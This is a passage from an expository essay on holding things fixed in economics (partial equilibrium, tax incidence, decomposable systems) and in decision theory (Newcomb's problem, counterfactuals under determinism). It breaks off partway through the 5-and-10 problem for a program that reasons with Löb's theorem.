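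Stigler's account explains why a supply curve slopes upward, but, as Nahid Aslanbeigui and Michele Naples pointed out in 1997, it doesn't make that curve independent of demand. If apples cost more to grow because rents have risen, pears cost more too, and the error of a tenth returns.

Paul Samuelson accused Sraffa of being biased towards older theories in which cost alone sets the price. Such a bias may explain why Sraffa liked his conclusion, but it doesn't show that his argument is wrong. Salanti notes that when Samuelson worked out in 1971 where Marshall's theory is consistent, he arrived at much the same boundaries as Sraffa.

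Saglam and Zaman go further than Sraffa with a small model. A hundred farmers each own a plot that can grow one unit of rice or one unit of wheat, and each wants to eat equal amounts of both when they cost the same. To draw a demand curve for rice, we must change its price while holding incomes fixed. But a rice farmer's income is the price of rice, and a higher price would lead wheat farmers to switch. If 50 farmers grow each crop, the two crops have the same price. If 70 happen to grow wheat and 30 rice, a unit of rice costs 2.33 units of wheat. Farmers who expect that price to last will all plant rice the next year.

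The model is a good illustration of a supposition that undermines itself, but weak evidence against partial analysis in general. With only two goods, rice takes up half of every budget and half of all the land, so it fails the textbook condition.

Other economists have defended Marshall's method on practical grounds. Mark Blaug wrote in 2009 that it sacrifices some logical generality for results that people can measure and use. Heinz Kurz and Neri Salvadori replied that economists need not choose between rigour and relevance. Giacomo Becattini had suggested earlier that Marshall helps with practical problems and Sraffa satisfies a desire for mathematical truth, and that we should not confuse the two.

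Salanti argues that the method survives because economists cannot do without it. He borrows an idea from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, that scientists do not give up a theory until they have another to replace it. Economists are also used to keeping many models and choosing one to suit the problem. Salanti adds that economists have no equivalent of the physicists' rule for combining several forces into one, so each new complication needs a new model with its own list of things held fixed.

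This explains convincingly what economists do, but they can't use it to judge whether a particular forecast is right. The total derivative combines separate effects, and it worked for the house and garden because we knew how much one displaced the other. With apples, we often don't know how much the rent of pear orchards will rise.

### A tax in one of a hundred towns

Partial analysis can give the wrong answer even when every neglected effect is tiny. The standard example comes from Bradford's *Factor prices may be constant but factor returns are not* (1978), and Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green repeat it in their textbook.

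Imagine 100 identical towns with one firm in each. The firms all make the same product and sell it at a fixed price. There are 1,000 workers, ten to a town, who will move to any town that pays more, so every town has the same wage, 100 dollars a day. Now one town charges its firm a tax of 1 dollar a day for each worker. Who ends up paying it?

In a partial analysis we study only the town with the tax. The town is one of a hundred, so we hold the wage elsewhere at 100 dollars. If the firm paid its workers less than that, they would leave, so the workers lose nothing and the firm bears the whole tax.

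To see what the other towns do, let $N$ be the number of towns, $w$ the common wage and $t$ the tax. A firm hires workers until the last one adds exactly as much to the value of its output as he costs. Write $f'(z)$ for what the last worker adds when there are $z$ of them. If the taxed firm employs $z_1$ workers and each of the others employs $z$, then

$$f'(z_1)=w+t,\qquad f'(z)=w,\qquad z_1+(N-1)z=1000.$$

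Introduce a small tax $dt$. All the firms start with the same number of workers, so $f'$ changes at the same rate $f''$ in every town:

$$f''\,dz_1=dw+dt,\qquad f''\,dz=dw,\qquad dz_1+(N-1)\,dz=0.$$

If we multiply the last equation by $f''$ and substitute the other two, we get

$$(dw+dt)+(N-1)\,dw=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=-\frac1N.$$

The result does not depend on the shape of $f$. With 100 towns, a tax of 1 dollar lowers the wage by 1 cent, from 100 dollars to 99.99. Most people would ignore a change this small, but across all 1,000 workers it adds up to 10 dollars a day. The tax on the town's ten workers raises about the same amount, so the workers as a group bear the whole tax.

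The taxed firm still loses almost as much as the partial analysis predicted, but the other 99 firms together gain nearly the same amount because their labour is now a cent cheaper. The table gives the changes in dollars a day if the last worker adds $200-10z$.

| | Wage held at 100 | Wage free to fall |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 workers | 0 | −10.00 |
| Firm in the taxed town | −9.95 | −9.85 |
| The other 99 firms | 0 | +9.90 |
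| Tax collected | +9.90 | +9.90 |

The remaining loss of 5 cents in each column is a second-order effect. The tax leads the firm to employ about a tenth of a worker less, and that labour produces slightly less elsewhere.

Making the town a smaller part of the economy doesn't help. With 1,000 towns and 10,000 workers, the wage would fall by only a tenth of a cent, but ten times as many workers would lose that amount, so their total loss would again be 10 dollars. A smaller tax doesn't help either, because the workers' loss shrinks in proportion and still equals the whole tax.

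The partial analysis still gives the wage to within a hundredth of a per cent and the taxed firm's loss to within about one per cent. It goes wrong only when we ask how much all the workers lose, because that total adds up the changes we left out. An effect that is small in each market can be neglected only if it is also small in the sum that answers the question. This matters a great deal for taxes, because Fullerton and Metcalf's survey *Tax Incidence* (2002) describes the purpose of such studies as finding out how the burden is divided among whole groups, such as consumers and workers.

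### Slow changes and weak links

Economists have tried to state in general terms when it is safe to hold something fixed. Schlicht (1985), in *Isolation and Aggregation in Economics*, proposes an isolation principle under which the things we hold fixed must change slowly compared with the process we are studying, and that process must not affect them much.

Schlicht applies the principle only when we want the result to describe the world directly. The principle doesn't restrict what we hold fixed as a step in a longer calculation, because we will let that vary later. The partial derivative for the house was such a step.

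One of Schlicht's examples is a market in which the price moves quickly and supply slowly. In the apple market after the change in fashion, let $Q$ be the amount that growers bring each week, in thousands of crates, and measure time in years:

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=k\,(115-2P-Q),\qquad \frac{dQ}{dt}=0.12\left(P-\frac Q3\right).$$

The price responds to a shortage as before, and growers plant more trees when the price is above $Q/3$, the price at which they would go on as they are. If we hold $Q$ at 60, the price should rise to 27.5, as we found earlier.

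If $k$ is 10, the price at first rises by about 3 euros a week. In the full system it peaks at 27.4 after three and a half months, then falls slowly towards 23 as the new trees bear fruit. Holding the orchards fixed therefore gives nearly the right answer for the first few months. But if $k$ is 0.1, the price adjusts as slowly as the orchards do. It peaks after ten years at only about 25.5, well below 27.5.

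Herbert Simon and Albert Ando proved a more general result in 1961 about nearly decomposable systems, which we can divide into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. For a short time, each group behaves almost as if the others did not exist. Later, the weak links matter, but by then the members of each group have settled into fixed proportions, so we can treat each group as a single quantity.

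Suppose two towns in the north of a country and two in the south all sell apples. Each week, traders move the price in every town 40 per cent of the way towards the price in the other town in its region, but only 0.5 per cent of the way towards each price in the other region.

| Week | Northern towns | Southern towns | Northern towns if we ignore the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00 and 16.00 | 34.00 and 26.00 | 24.00 and 16.00 |
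| 3 | 20.32 and 20.27 | 29.73 and 29.68 | 20.03 and 19.97 |
| 100 | 24.34 and 24.34 | 25.66 and 25.66 | 20.00 and 20.00 |

Someone who ignores the south is wrong by about 30 cents after three weeks and by more than 4 euros after a hundred, although the link between the regions is as weak as ever. Marshall worried about this kind of error when broad forces are held still for a generation. But by then we no longer need to follow four prices. We can treat each region as one market, with prices that start at 20 and 30 euros and a gap between them that shrinks by 2 per cent a week.

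Franklin Fisher and Ando discussed these results in 1962 as theorems about *ceteris paribus*, together with an extension to systems in which influence is strong in one direction and weak in the other. The taxed town is such a system, because the national wage strongly affects the town but the town hardly affects the national wage.

So as far as the wage is concerned, the tax satisfies every condition for leaving out the rest of the country. But these conditions limit only the error in each price or wage, not the sum of those errors over a thousand workers.

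### A tuition subsidy

A nationwide change can have a very different effect from a small one. *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998), by James Heckman, Lance Lochner and Christopher Taber, estimates the effect of a 500-dollar increase in the government's college tuition subsidy in the United States. College attendance would rise by 5.3 per cent if wages stayed the same, but by only 0.46 per cent if wages adjusted.

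People go to college partly because graduates earn more. If many more people graduate, employers no longer have to pay them as much more than other workers, and college becomes less attractive. In these estimates, the fall in graduates' relative pay cancels more than nine tenths of the subsidy's effect.

The estimate of 5.3 per cent is roughly what we should expect if a few randomly chosen students received the extra 500 dollars, because they would be too few to affect anyone's pay. But a researcher who ran that experiment perfectly and used the result to predict the effect of a national subsidy could be wrong by a factor of more than ten. Kreps's orchards have the same problem on a smaller scale.

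The size of the difference depends on the model that Heckman, Lochner and Taber used, and especially on how easily employers can replace graduates with other workers. If employers could do so very easily, extra graduates would hardly lower graduates' relative pay, and the two estimates would be close.

### The Carnot cycle

Some philosophers doubt that economics can find real laws when it depends so heavily on idealisations like these. *What's the point of ceteris paribus?* (Jhun 2018) argues in reply that thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, proceeds in much the same way, and compares supply and demand curves with the Carnot cycle.

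The Carnot cycle describes an ideal engine. A gas takes in heat at a high temperature, pushes a piston, and gives off some of the heat at a low temperature, and it stays in equilibrium the whole time. For this to be exactly true, the piston would have to move infinitely slowly, so the engine would never complete a stroke. Yet engineers learn from it that no engine working between 500 and 300 kelvin can turn more than

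$$1-\frac{300}{500}=40\%$$

of its heat into work. On Jhun's account, both sciences help us understand a system in terms of how efficiently it performs. Salanti makes a similar point about perfect competition, which no real market achieves but which economists use as a standard for measuring waste.

The comparison fits Schlicht's principle well. In a real engine, pressure differences even out at roughly the speed of sound, much faster than the piston moves, so we can usually treat the pressure as uniform. Heat passes through the cylinder walls far more slowly, which is one reason real engines do not reach 40 per cent.

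But Carnot's result is also a limit, which the second law of thermodynamics guarantees no real engine can exceed, whereas a partial equilibrium forecast can be too low or too high. We predicted that apples would cost 23 euros, and they cost 23.33 because people switched from pears. If people liked to eat apples and pears together, so that each extra euro on the price of pears *reduced* the demand for apples by 1,000 crates, apples would have cost 22.73 euros.

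## A person who chooses in a deterministic world

Before Ted got up to fetch his beer, he may have compared going to the fridge with staying on the sofa. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature had already ruled out his staying there.

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, presents the difficulty as a clash between statements that all seem true:

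1. If Ted had stayed on the sofa, nothing would have violated a law of nature.
2. If Ted had stayed on the sofa, the universe would still have begun in the same state.
3. If Ted had stayed on the sofa, something would have been different.

In a deterministic world, the same beginning and the same laws lead to the same history, including Ted's walk to the fridge. So if staying would have changed neither the beginning nor the laws, it would have changed nothing, and the third statement is false. Few philosophers accept this, because then no choice would make a difference to anything. Most suppose that if Ted had stayed, either a law would have failed or the past would have been different. Which of these they suppose matters to decision theorists, because on one leading theory a rational person chooses by asking what each act would bring about.

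### Newcomb's problem

A predictor shows you a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take only the opaque box or both. Yesterday the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. She is right about 99 people in 100. The philosopher Robert Nozick published this puzzle in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb.

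Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out for you. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would bring about the best expected results, with everything the act does not cause held fixed. If $A$ is an act, $S$ a possible state of the world and $V(A,S)$ the value of doing $A$ in that state, the two theories calculate

$$\text{evidential value}=\sum_S P(S\mid A)\,V(A,S),$$

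$$\text{causal value}=\sum_S P_A(S)\,V(A,S).$$

$P(S\mid A)$ is the probability of $S$ given that you do $A$, while $P_A(S)$ is the probability that $S$ would be the case if you were to do $A$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the causal theory lets probabilities depend on an act only through what the act causes. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) illustrates the difference with a Rolex. Learning that you own one gives you some evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer.

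For someone who takes only the opaque box, the evidential value is $0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000$ dollars. For someone who takes both, it is

$$0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.99\times 1{,}000=11{,}000.$$

The evidential theory therefore recommends one box. On the causal theory, your choice cannot affect what the predictor did yesterday. If $p$ is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking it alone is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p$, and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000$. Both boxes are better by 1,000 dollars, whatever $p$ is. (Functional decision theory, a third view, asks what would follow if your decision procedure gave a different answer.)

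People who take one box usually leave richer than people who take both. Causal decision theorists reply that each one-boxer would have left with 1,000 dollars more by taking both. This counterfactual varies the choice and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, much as we varied $x$ and held $y$ fixed to find a partial derivative. Evidential decision theory lets the contents vary with the choice, as they do in the predictor's record, although the choice does not cause them to vary.

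### Lewis's small miracle

In a deterministic world, the causal theorist has to explain how the choice could vary while the past stayed the same. The usual explanation comes from David Lewis, whose theory of counterfactuals Butterfield applied to the paths of a ball. If Ted had stayed on the sofa, everything would have been exactly as it was until shortly before he actually got up. Then one neuron in his brain would have behaved in a way that the actual laws forbid, causing him to stay, and everything afterwards would have followed those laws again. Lewis called such a small, local breach of law a miracle.

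The alternative is to keep the laws and change the past. If the laws are deterministic in both directions of time, the world must differ at every earlier moment. The philosopher Cian Dorr accepts this and argues that the differences would usually be microscopic. Both views sound strange. Gallow points out that on Lewis's view, had you decided not to read his article, your decision would have had profound implications for fundamental physics.

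Lewis's view may also seem to give people magical powers. Uzquiano, in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, quotes Lewis's imagined opponent, who asks, "Can you also bend spoons?" Lewis answered that Ted was able to stay on the sofa, and that if he had stayed, a law would have failed. It does not follow that Ted was able to make a law fail. For that, his staying would itself have to violate a law or cause an event that did. But the neuron would have misfired before he stayed, and his staying would not have caused the misfire.

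Pruss (2010), in *Lewis on what we can do*, identifies the principle that Lewis has to reject: if I can do something, and B would be the case if I did it, then I can make B happen. This principle has ordinary exceptions. Suppose you would go to a party only if an invitation had arrived. You can go, and if you went, an invitation would have arrived, but you cannot make one arrive by going.

In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee defends this distinction but finds a weakness in Lewis's wider view. For Lewis, the laws are the regularities in the simplest and most informative true description of everything that happens. Beebee argues that someone who holds this view of laws cannot rule out that we are able to perform miracles, and that Lewis would need a different account of abilities to rule it out.

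For most purposes we do not have to choose between a small miracle and a slightly different past. LeRoy allowed suppositions about the quantity of apples if every way of bringing the change about led to the same result, and Ted's case is similar. The beer is still in the fridge at half-time whether a neuron misfires or a few particles were in slightly different places in 1900, provided the change in the past makes no visible difference until he decides.

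### Ahmed's bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a bet in which the difference matters. In the version in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy has a slip of paper with a proposition P on it, and Suzie must choose between two bets on P. She raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. Suzie is certain that the world is deterministic.

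| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins 10 dollars | loses 1 dollar |
| Bet 2 | wins 1 dollar | loses 10 dollars |

Nothing Suzie does now can affect the world of 10 million BC. On Lewis's account, that distant past would be the same whichever bet she took. So would the truth of P, because P depends only on that past and on what the *actual* laws make of it. If $p$ is her probability for P, the causal values of the bets are

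$$\text{Bet 1: }\;10p-(1-p)=11p-1,$$

$$\text{Bet 2: }\;p-10(1-p)=11p-10.$$

Bet 1 is better by 9 dollars, whatever $p$ is. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past did not determine her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses a dollar. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins a dollar. A bookmaker who offered these bets could be sure of collecting a dollar from everyone who followed the causal theory.

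Bet 1 pays 10 dollars only to someone who raises her hand after the past has determined that she will lower it, which would take a miracle. The draft concludes that Bet 1 amounts to betting 1 dollar, at odds of 10 to 1, that something will break the laws of nature within the next few minutes, which Suzie is certain won't happen.

Many people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem do not want to take Bet 1. According to the draft, everyone who heard about the case in philosophy seminars and pubs preferred Bet 2, including causal decision theorists, who denied that their theory recommended Bet 1. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that taking Bet 1 is harder to accept than taking both boxes. The case also requires only a person who believes in determinism, not a fantastic predictor.

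The problem also arises without determinism, so it can't be avoided by saying that nobody makes free choices in a deterministic world and that decision theory therefore doesn't apply there. Suppose the laws are a matter of chance, and that a past state Q is true for 80 per cent of people who take Bet 2 and false for 80 per cent of people who take Bet 1. Bet 1 now wins 3 dollars if Q is true and loses 1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins 1 if Q is true and loses 3 if it is false. According to the causal theory, Bet 1 is better by 2 dollars, but people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while people who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents.

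Smaller stakes do not help either. If we divide the payoffs by a hundred, Suzie loses a cent instead of a dollar, but she still picks the losing bet. The misfiring neuron changes the world only slightly, and for Ted we could ignore what it left out. But Suzie's payoff depends on what it leaves out, the connection between her act and the distant past. The tax in one of a hundred towns raised a similar problem, because that question was also about the sum of the changes we had ignored.

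### A bet on the laws

Suzie would do better if she followed Dorr, kept the laws and let the past vary. P would then be true if she took Bet 2 and false if she took Bet 1, so Bet 2 would win. Schwarz's *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* reports Ahmed's objection that such a theory relies on a kind of dependence that is not causal. Gallow adds a practical objection, using two bets in which somebody is certain of the facts:

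- In a bet on the laws, you are certain that no miracle ever happens. Bet *a* pays 10 dollars if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet *b* pays 1 dollar if there is no miracle and 11 if there is one.
- In a bet on the beginning, you are certain that the universe began in a particular state. Bet *a* pays 10 dollars if it did and nothing if it did not. Bet *b* pays 1 dollar if it did and 11 if it did not.

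In both cases you should obviously take *a*, which you are certain will pay 10 dollars, while *b* would pay 1. But in the bet on the laws, reasoning with Lewis's miracles makes *b* look better by a dollar whichever you are going to take. If you are going to take *a*, you will get 10 dollars, but if you took *b* instead, there would be a miracle and you would get 11. If you are going to take *b*, you will get 1 dollar, but if you took *a* instead, there would be a miracle and you would get nothing. Dorr's approach gives the right answer in this bet but wrongly favors *b* in the bet on the beginning. Its defenders can say that hardly anyone cares about the exact initial state of the universe, so an odd result there is tolerable.

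Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that the conflict extends beyond these two accounts of counterfactuals. His proof covers every theory that values an act by supposing that you do it, adjusting your probabilities by whatever rule, and averaging the values of the possible outcomes. The causal and evidential formulas above both work this way.

Let D be a deterministic theory of physics that you think is probably true. Let H be the proposition that D and the state of the world at the start of 1900 together entail that you now raise your hand. Elga describes two choices. In the first, you care only about telling the truth, and you raise your hand to say that D is true or keep it down to say that D is false. In the second, which is a Newcomb problem about the past, you get $1,000,000 if H is true and another $1,000 if you keep your hand down. A causal decision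 theorist will want to raise their hand in the first case and keep it down in the second.

Write $P_R$ for your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand and $P_N$ for those on the supposition that you do not. The two answers then require

$$P_R(D)\le P_R(H)\le P_N(H)\le P_N(\text{not }D)<P_R(D).$$

The first step holds because, if you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true. The second holds because keeping your hand down has to be better, however small the extra payment. The third holds because, if you keep your hand down and H is true, D must be false. The last holds because raising your hand has to be the better way to tell the truth about D. Together, these steps imply that $P_R(D)$ is less than itself, so no theory of this kind can give both answers.

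Elga also shows directly why we cannot hold everything beyond our control fixed. If supposing an act changed neither the probability of H nor that of D, the same reasoning would give

$$P(D)\le P(H)\le 1-P(D),$$

and $P(D)$ could be at most one half. Anyone who thinks the deterministic theory is more likely true than false has to let either the past or the laws vary with the act. Elga accepts causal decision theory but does not choose among the ways out, each of which he finds costly.

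### Is it a decision at all?

Some defenders of the causal theory say Suzie has no decision to make. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, discuss Jordan Howard Sobel's argument that she cannot consistently think of both bets as open, since she knows the past has ruled one out. But if this argument worked, nobody who believed in determinism could decide anything, even whether to take an umbrella.

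The philosopher Jenann Ismael's work on prediction gives a better account of what Suzie can regard as open. Imagine a lamp that reads a forecast of whether it will be on or off and does the opposite. The lamp can be completely deterministic, and a forecast it doesn't read may well be correct, but any forecast it reads must be wrong. So even in a deterministic world, it may be impossible to tell a system truthfully what it is about to do.

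If Suzie always follows the causal theory, she is a little like the lamp. Billy can never truthfully tell her that P is true. If he says so and she believes him, she compares winning 10 dollars with winning 1 and takes Bet 1, which means P was false. He can truthfully tell her that P is false, because she will then prefer losing 1 dollar to losing 10 and still take Bet 1. Ismael's argument explains why Suzie can deliberate without already having the answer, but it does not make the 10 dollars available.

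James Joyce defends a more careful version of Sobel's reply. When you decide whether to take the umbrella, you can divide the possibilities into rain and no rain, and neither settles what you will do. But Suzie's payoffs depend on P, which settles her choice. Joyce argues that if she works through the table, she is only finding out which bet she will take.

Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case that has three acts, where each of three possible pasts rules out a different one. The first act pays 100 dollars in the past that rules it out and nothing in the others. Each of the other two pays nothing in the past that rules it out and 10 dollars in the others. Whichever past is actual, two acts remain possible, so even Joyce should count this as a real choice. It would still be foolish to choose the first act for the 100 dollars. We therefore need a rule that excludes that payoff without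 discarding the whole decision.

### Leaving out what nobody can win

Sandgren and Williamson propose such a rule, Selective Causal Decision Theory. For each act, we cross out the states in which doing that act would break a law. We then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and calculate the causal value as before. For Bet 1, we cross out the column where P is true, which leaves a loss of 1 dollar. For Bet 2, we cross out the column where P is false, which leaves a gain of 1 dollar, so Suzie takes Bet 2.

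They argue that it may be true that Suzie would win 10 dollars if P were true and she took Bet 1, but that this counterfactual is irrelevant to her decision. In another of their examples, Simone can bet on a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99 per cent likely. She wins a car worth 10,000 dollars if it is true and loses 10 dollars if it is false, but she knows that its truth would determine her not to bet. The ordinary causal value of the bet is nearly 9,900 dollars. The selective value is a loss of 10 dollars, which is the only result that anyone who takes the bet will ever get.

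In an ordinary Newcomb problem, no law prevents the predictor from making a mistake, so we rule nothing out and take both boxes. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that the selective theory can recommend taking both boxes in every version of the problem.

The proposal also faces a problem when people are not quite certain. Suppose Suzie is only 99 per cent sure that whether P is true determines her choice. If we cross out an outcome only when she is certain that it breaks a law, we cross out none, and Bet 1 is again better by 9 dollars. Yet if the remaining 1 per cent of cases all go the other way, people who take Bet 1 lose 89 cents on average and people who take Bet 2 gain 89 cents. Sandgren and Williamson also consider crossing out outcomes that are very likely to break a law, or that the agent knows would break one, but they do not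 choose between these rules.

Elga notes that the selective theory was not meant to handle bets on the laws by itself. Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests either adding impossible worlds to the theory of counterfactuals or describing the bets in terms that always refer to the actual laws. With impossible worlds, we could suppose that Suzie acts differently while the past and the laws both stay the same, but we would then need another way to decide what follows in a world where a contradiction is true.

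### Keeping the past and the laws

Gallow tries to keep both without using impossible worlds. He represents the situation with a causal model, which lists variables and how they influence one another. To find out what would happen if Ted stayed on the sofa, we intervene on his choice, setting that variable from outside and cutting it off from its usual causes. We leave alone whatever his choice does not influence. One model contains his choice and whether there is a miracle, and another contains his choice and the beginning of the universe. In each, his choice makes no difference to the other variable. So if Ted had stayed, there would have been no miracle, and the universe would have begun in the same state.

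This does not lead to a contradiction because Gallow does not allow all three variables in one model. The variables in a model must be able to take any combination of values, and here one combination is impossible. We therefore cannot join the two counterfactuals and conclude that Ted would have stayed with both the beginning and the laws unchanged.

Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, makes the related observation that facts outside our control can together entail a fact within our control. Gallow supports this with the example of a coin that you could have flipped but did not. You could not have made sure that it landed heads, nor that it landed tails, but you could have made sure that it landed one way or the other by flipping it.

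Gallow's theory gives the right answers in his bets on the laws and on the beginning, and it satisfies both of Elga's demands. It is less successful when a bet depends on the two together. Suppose bet *a* pays 10 dollars if the universe began in the expected state and there are no miracles, and nothing otherwise. Bet *b* pays 1 dollar if both conditions hold and 11 dollars otherwise. You are certain that both hold. Gallow thinks it is unclear what you should do, and that the case is therefore not a counterexample to causal decision theory. This is hard to accept, because you are certain that *a* will pay 10 dollars and *b* will pay 1.

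The theory doesn't help Suzie either. It holds the distant past fixed when she changes her bet, so P stays the same and Bet 1 is still better by 9 dollars. In the house example, we could also hold the floor and the garden fixed in turn, but we had a formula that combined the two effects into the right price. Gallow has no such formula for the past and the laws.

Elga considers a theory in which what we hold fixed depends on the context. On this theory, we hold the laws fixed when betting on the laws and the past fixed when betting on the past. McNamara also appeals to context in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. We used context to deal with Caesar and the atom bomb, where people could hold either his character or his weapons fixed. But Elga warns that it is hard to say in general how the decision determines the context, especially when a bet concerns both the past and the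 laws.

### Predicting one's own choice

Fusco defends the causal theory by looking at how people's expectations change while they make up their minds. A predictor has left you money in one of two towns in New Jersey. If she predicted that you would stay in Hoboken, she left 10 dollars there, and if she predicted that you would go to Secaucus, she left 15 dollars there. You usually stay in Hoboken, so you begin 75 per cent sure that you will stay and that she predicted it. Staying is then worth 7.50 dollars and going 3.75. But suppose you get on the bus and become 90 per cent sure that you are going to Secaucus. Going is now worth 13.50 dollars and staying only 1. So whichever town you choose, your choice will look right to you by the time you have made it.

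Elga's proof uses the same probabilities in both of his problems. Fusco replies that the prizes can change what you expect to do, and therefore your opinion of what the past determined. You can start both problems with the same probabilities but have different ones when you act. On her view, you may then raise your hand to endorse the laws and keep it down in the Newcomb problem.

This removes one assumption of the proof, but Elga's shorter argument still applies. If you still think D is more likely true than false, you cannot hold both D and H fixed, whatever probabilities you end up with. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different, because the traveller in New Jersey can decide without knowing. Someone betting on the laws cannot ignore the question so easily, since the payoff depends on it. Fusco's reply doesn't help Suzie, because Bet 1 is better by 9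 dollars whatever she expects to do.

Fusco's reply also assumes that people can assign probabilities to their own acts while they are deciding. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied this, and Wolfgang Spohn held a similar view. We often measure people's probabilities by the bets they would accept. But if you offer Suzie 10 dollars for raising her hand, what she would pay for the offer doesn't show how likely she thought she was to raise it, since she can just raise it and collect. Levi also argued that if she is already certain she will not take a bet, she no longer treats it as an option. Critics reply that we predict our own choices all the time, as when you are 95 per cent sure that you will order your usual coffee but still read the menu.

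If Levi is right, Suzie cannot assign a probability to P while she deliberates, because P is true if and only if she takes Bet 2. She therefore cannot calculate $11p-1$ or $11p-10$. But she can still see from the table that Bet 1 is better in both columns, so Ahmed's problem remains.

Wolfgang Schwarz instead proposes that we represent the options people choose between by special formal objects, sometimes called virtual options. If an option were a real movement of the hand, it would imply that the hand moves, which the person may not know beforehand, and in a deterministic world it would also have implications for the distant past. A virtual option carries no such information by itself, so we can combine it with any past and any laws without contradiction.

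This is similar to Hamiltonian mechanics, where we varied a ball's momentum separately from its velocity and the comparison gave us back the true relation between the two. With virtual options, we can write down the outcome in which P is true and Suzie takes Bet 1, but we still have to decide whether its 10 dollars should count. If we connect the option to the movement of her hand and to what she knows about the laws, the 10 dollars should not count.

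### Giving up the counterfactual

Ahmed concludes that we should use evidential decision theory. Suzie knows that P is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1, so the evidential value of Bet 2 is a gain of 1 dollar and that of Bet 1 is a loss of 1 dollar. She only has to consider two pasts that are both possible as far as she knows, without supposing that a law fails or that the past is different from what it was. Ahmed pictures her as choosing between roads that were separate all along, rather than standing at a fork in one road, and her choice settles which road she has been travelling on.

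The evidential theory also gives the right answers in Gallow's bets, including the combined one, because it relies on what you are certain is actually true. But it may count good news in an act's favor even when the act does nothing to bring that news about. If rich people buy Rolexes, someone unsure of their wealth might buy one because doing so would be a sign that they are rich. An evidentialist can reply that people usually know enough about their finances for the purchase to tell them nothing new. An evidentialist cannot give this reply in Newcomb's problem, where the theory recommends giving up 1,000 dollars although the contents of the opaque box are already settled.

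Even if Ahmed is right about decisions, we may still need counterfactuals for other purposes. Gallow points out that good scientific explanations often depend on what would have happened otherwise, whether or not anyone is free to choose. If Ted spills his beer on a laptop and it stops working, part of the explanation is that it would have kept working if he had stayed on the sofa. A repairer can support this by testing similar laptops with and without beer. We can't run a similar test of the claim that Suzie would have won 10 dollars with Bet 1 if P was true, because under the actual laws nobody can take Bet 1 when P is true.

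## A program that asks what would happen if it returned another answer

If Ted had stayed on the sofa, either the past or a law of nature would have been different. Both suppositions are strange, but neither contradicts logic. It can be harder to suppose that a computer program returned a different answer. For example, a program that returns the larger of two numbers returns 10 when given 5 and 10, and this is as much a matter of mathematics as the fact that 10 is larger than 5. No change in the past or in the laws of nature would make this code return 5 on this input. If a cosmic ray hit the computer and made the screen show 5, the computer would have failed to run the program.

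So the supposition that this program returns 5 is a counterpossible. Counterpossibles about what would follow if a program returned an output it does not return are called logical counterfactuals.

A programmer who wants to know which answer gives the better result can write one version of the program that returns 5 and another that returns 10, and run both. She doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. It is harder when the program itself has to choose, and can read its own code and work out what the code does. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how such a program should picture a world in which a deterministic part does something it does not actually do. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which wanted an exact account of good decisions before anyone built machines more capable than people.

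In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider the possibility that intelligent machines will get stuck when they foresee their own choices. It interests them because it reveals a gap in our understanding of even the simplest decisions, not because they worry it will happen.

### Five dollars or ten

The main example is a program that can take either 5 dollars or 10 and whose only goal is to get as much money as possible. Suppose it already assigns probability 1 to taking the 5. To calculate the value of taking the 10 with conditional probability, it must divide by the probability that it takes the 10, which is zero, so the calculation has no result.

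Logic seems to offer a solution, because a material conditional, "if A, then B", makes sense even when A is false. It is true unless A is true and B is false. For example, "If Paris is in Spain, then 2 + 2 = 5" is true because Paris is not in Spain.

Demski and Garrabrant's program spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I return 5, I get $x$, and if I return 10, I get $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. It gets whatever amount it returns, in dollars. If it searches for long enough, it takes the 5 dollars, although we would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10.

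The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. One might expect a system of proof to be able to vouch for itself, by proving of any sentence that if the sentence has a proof, it is true. Löb showed that a system can do this only for sentences that it can prove anyway. Ordinary arithmetic, for example, cannot prove "if there is a proof that 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3", unless arithmetic is inconsistent. This also gives us an unusual way to prove things. To show that a sentence $P$ has a proof, it is enough to prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true. With $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable", the theorem is

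$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P.$$

Now let $P$ be the sentence "if the program returns 5, it gets 5, and if it returns 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof.
2. The program finds the proof, and since 5 is more than 0, it returns 5.
3. It then gets 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. It does not return 10, so the second half is true as well, like the sentence about Paris.
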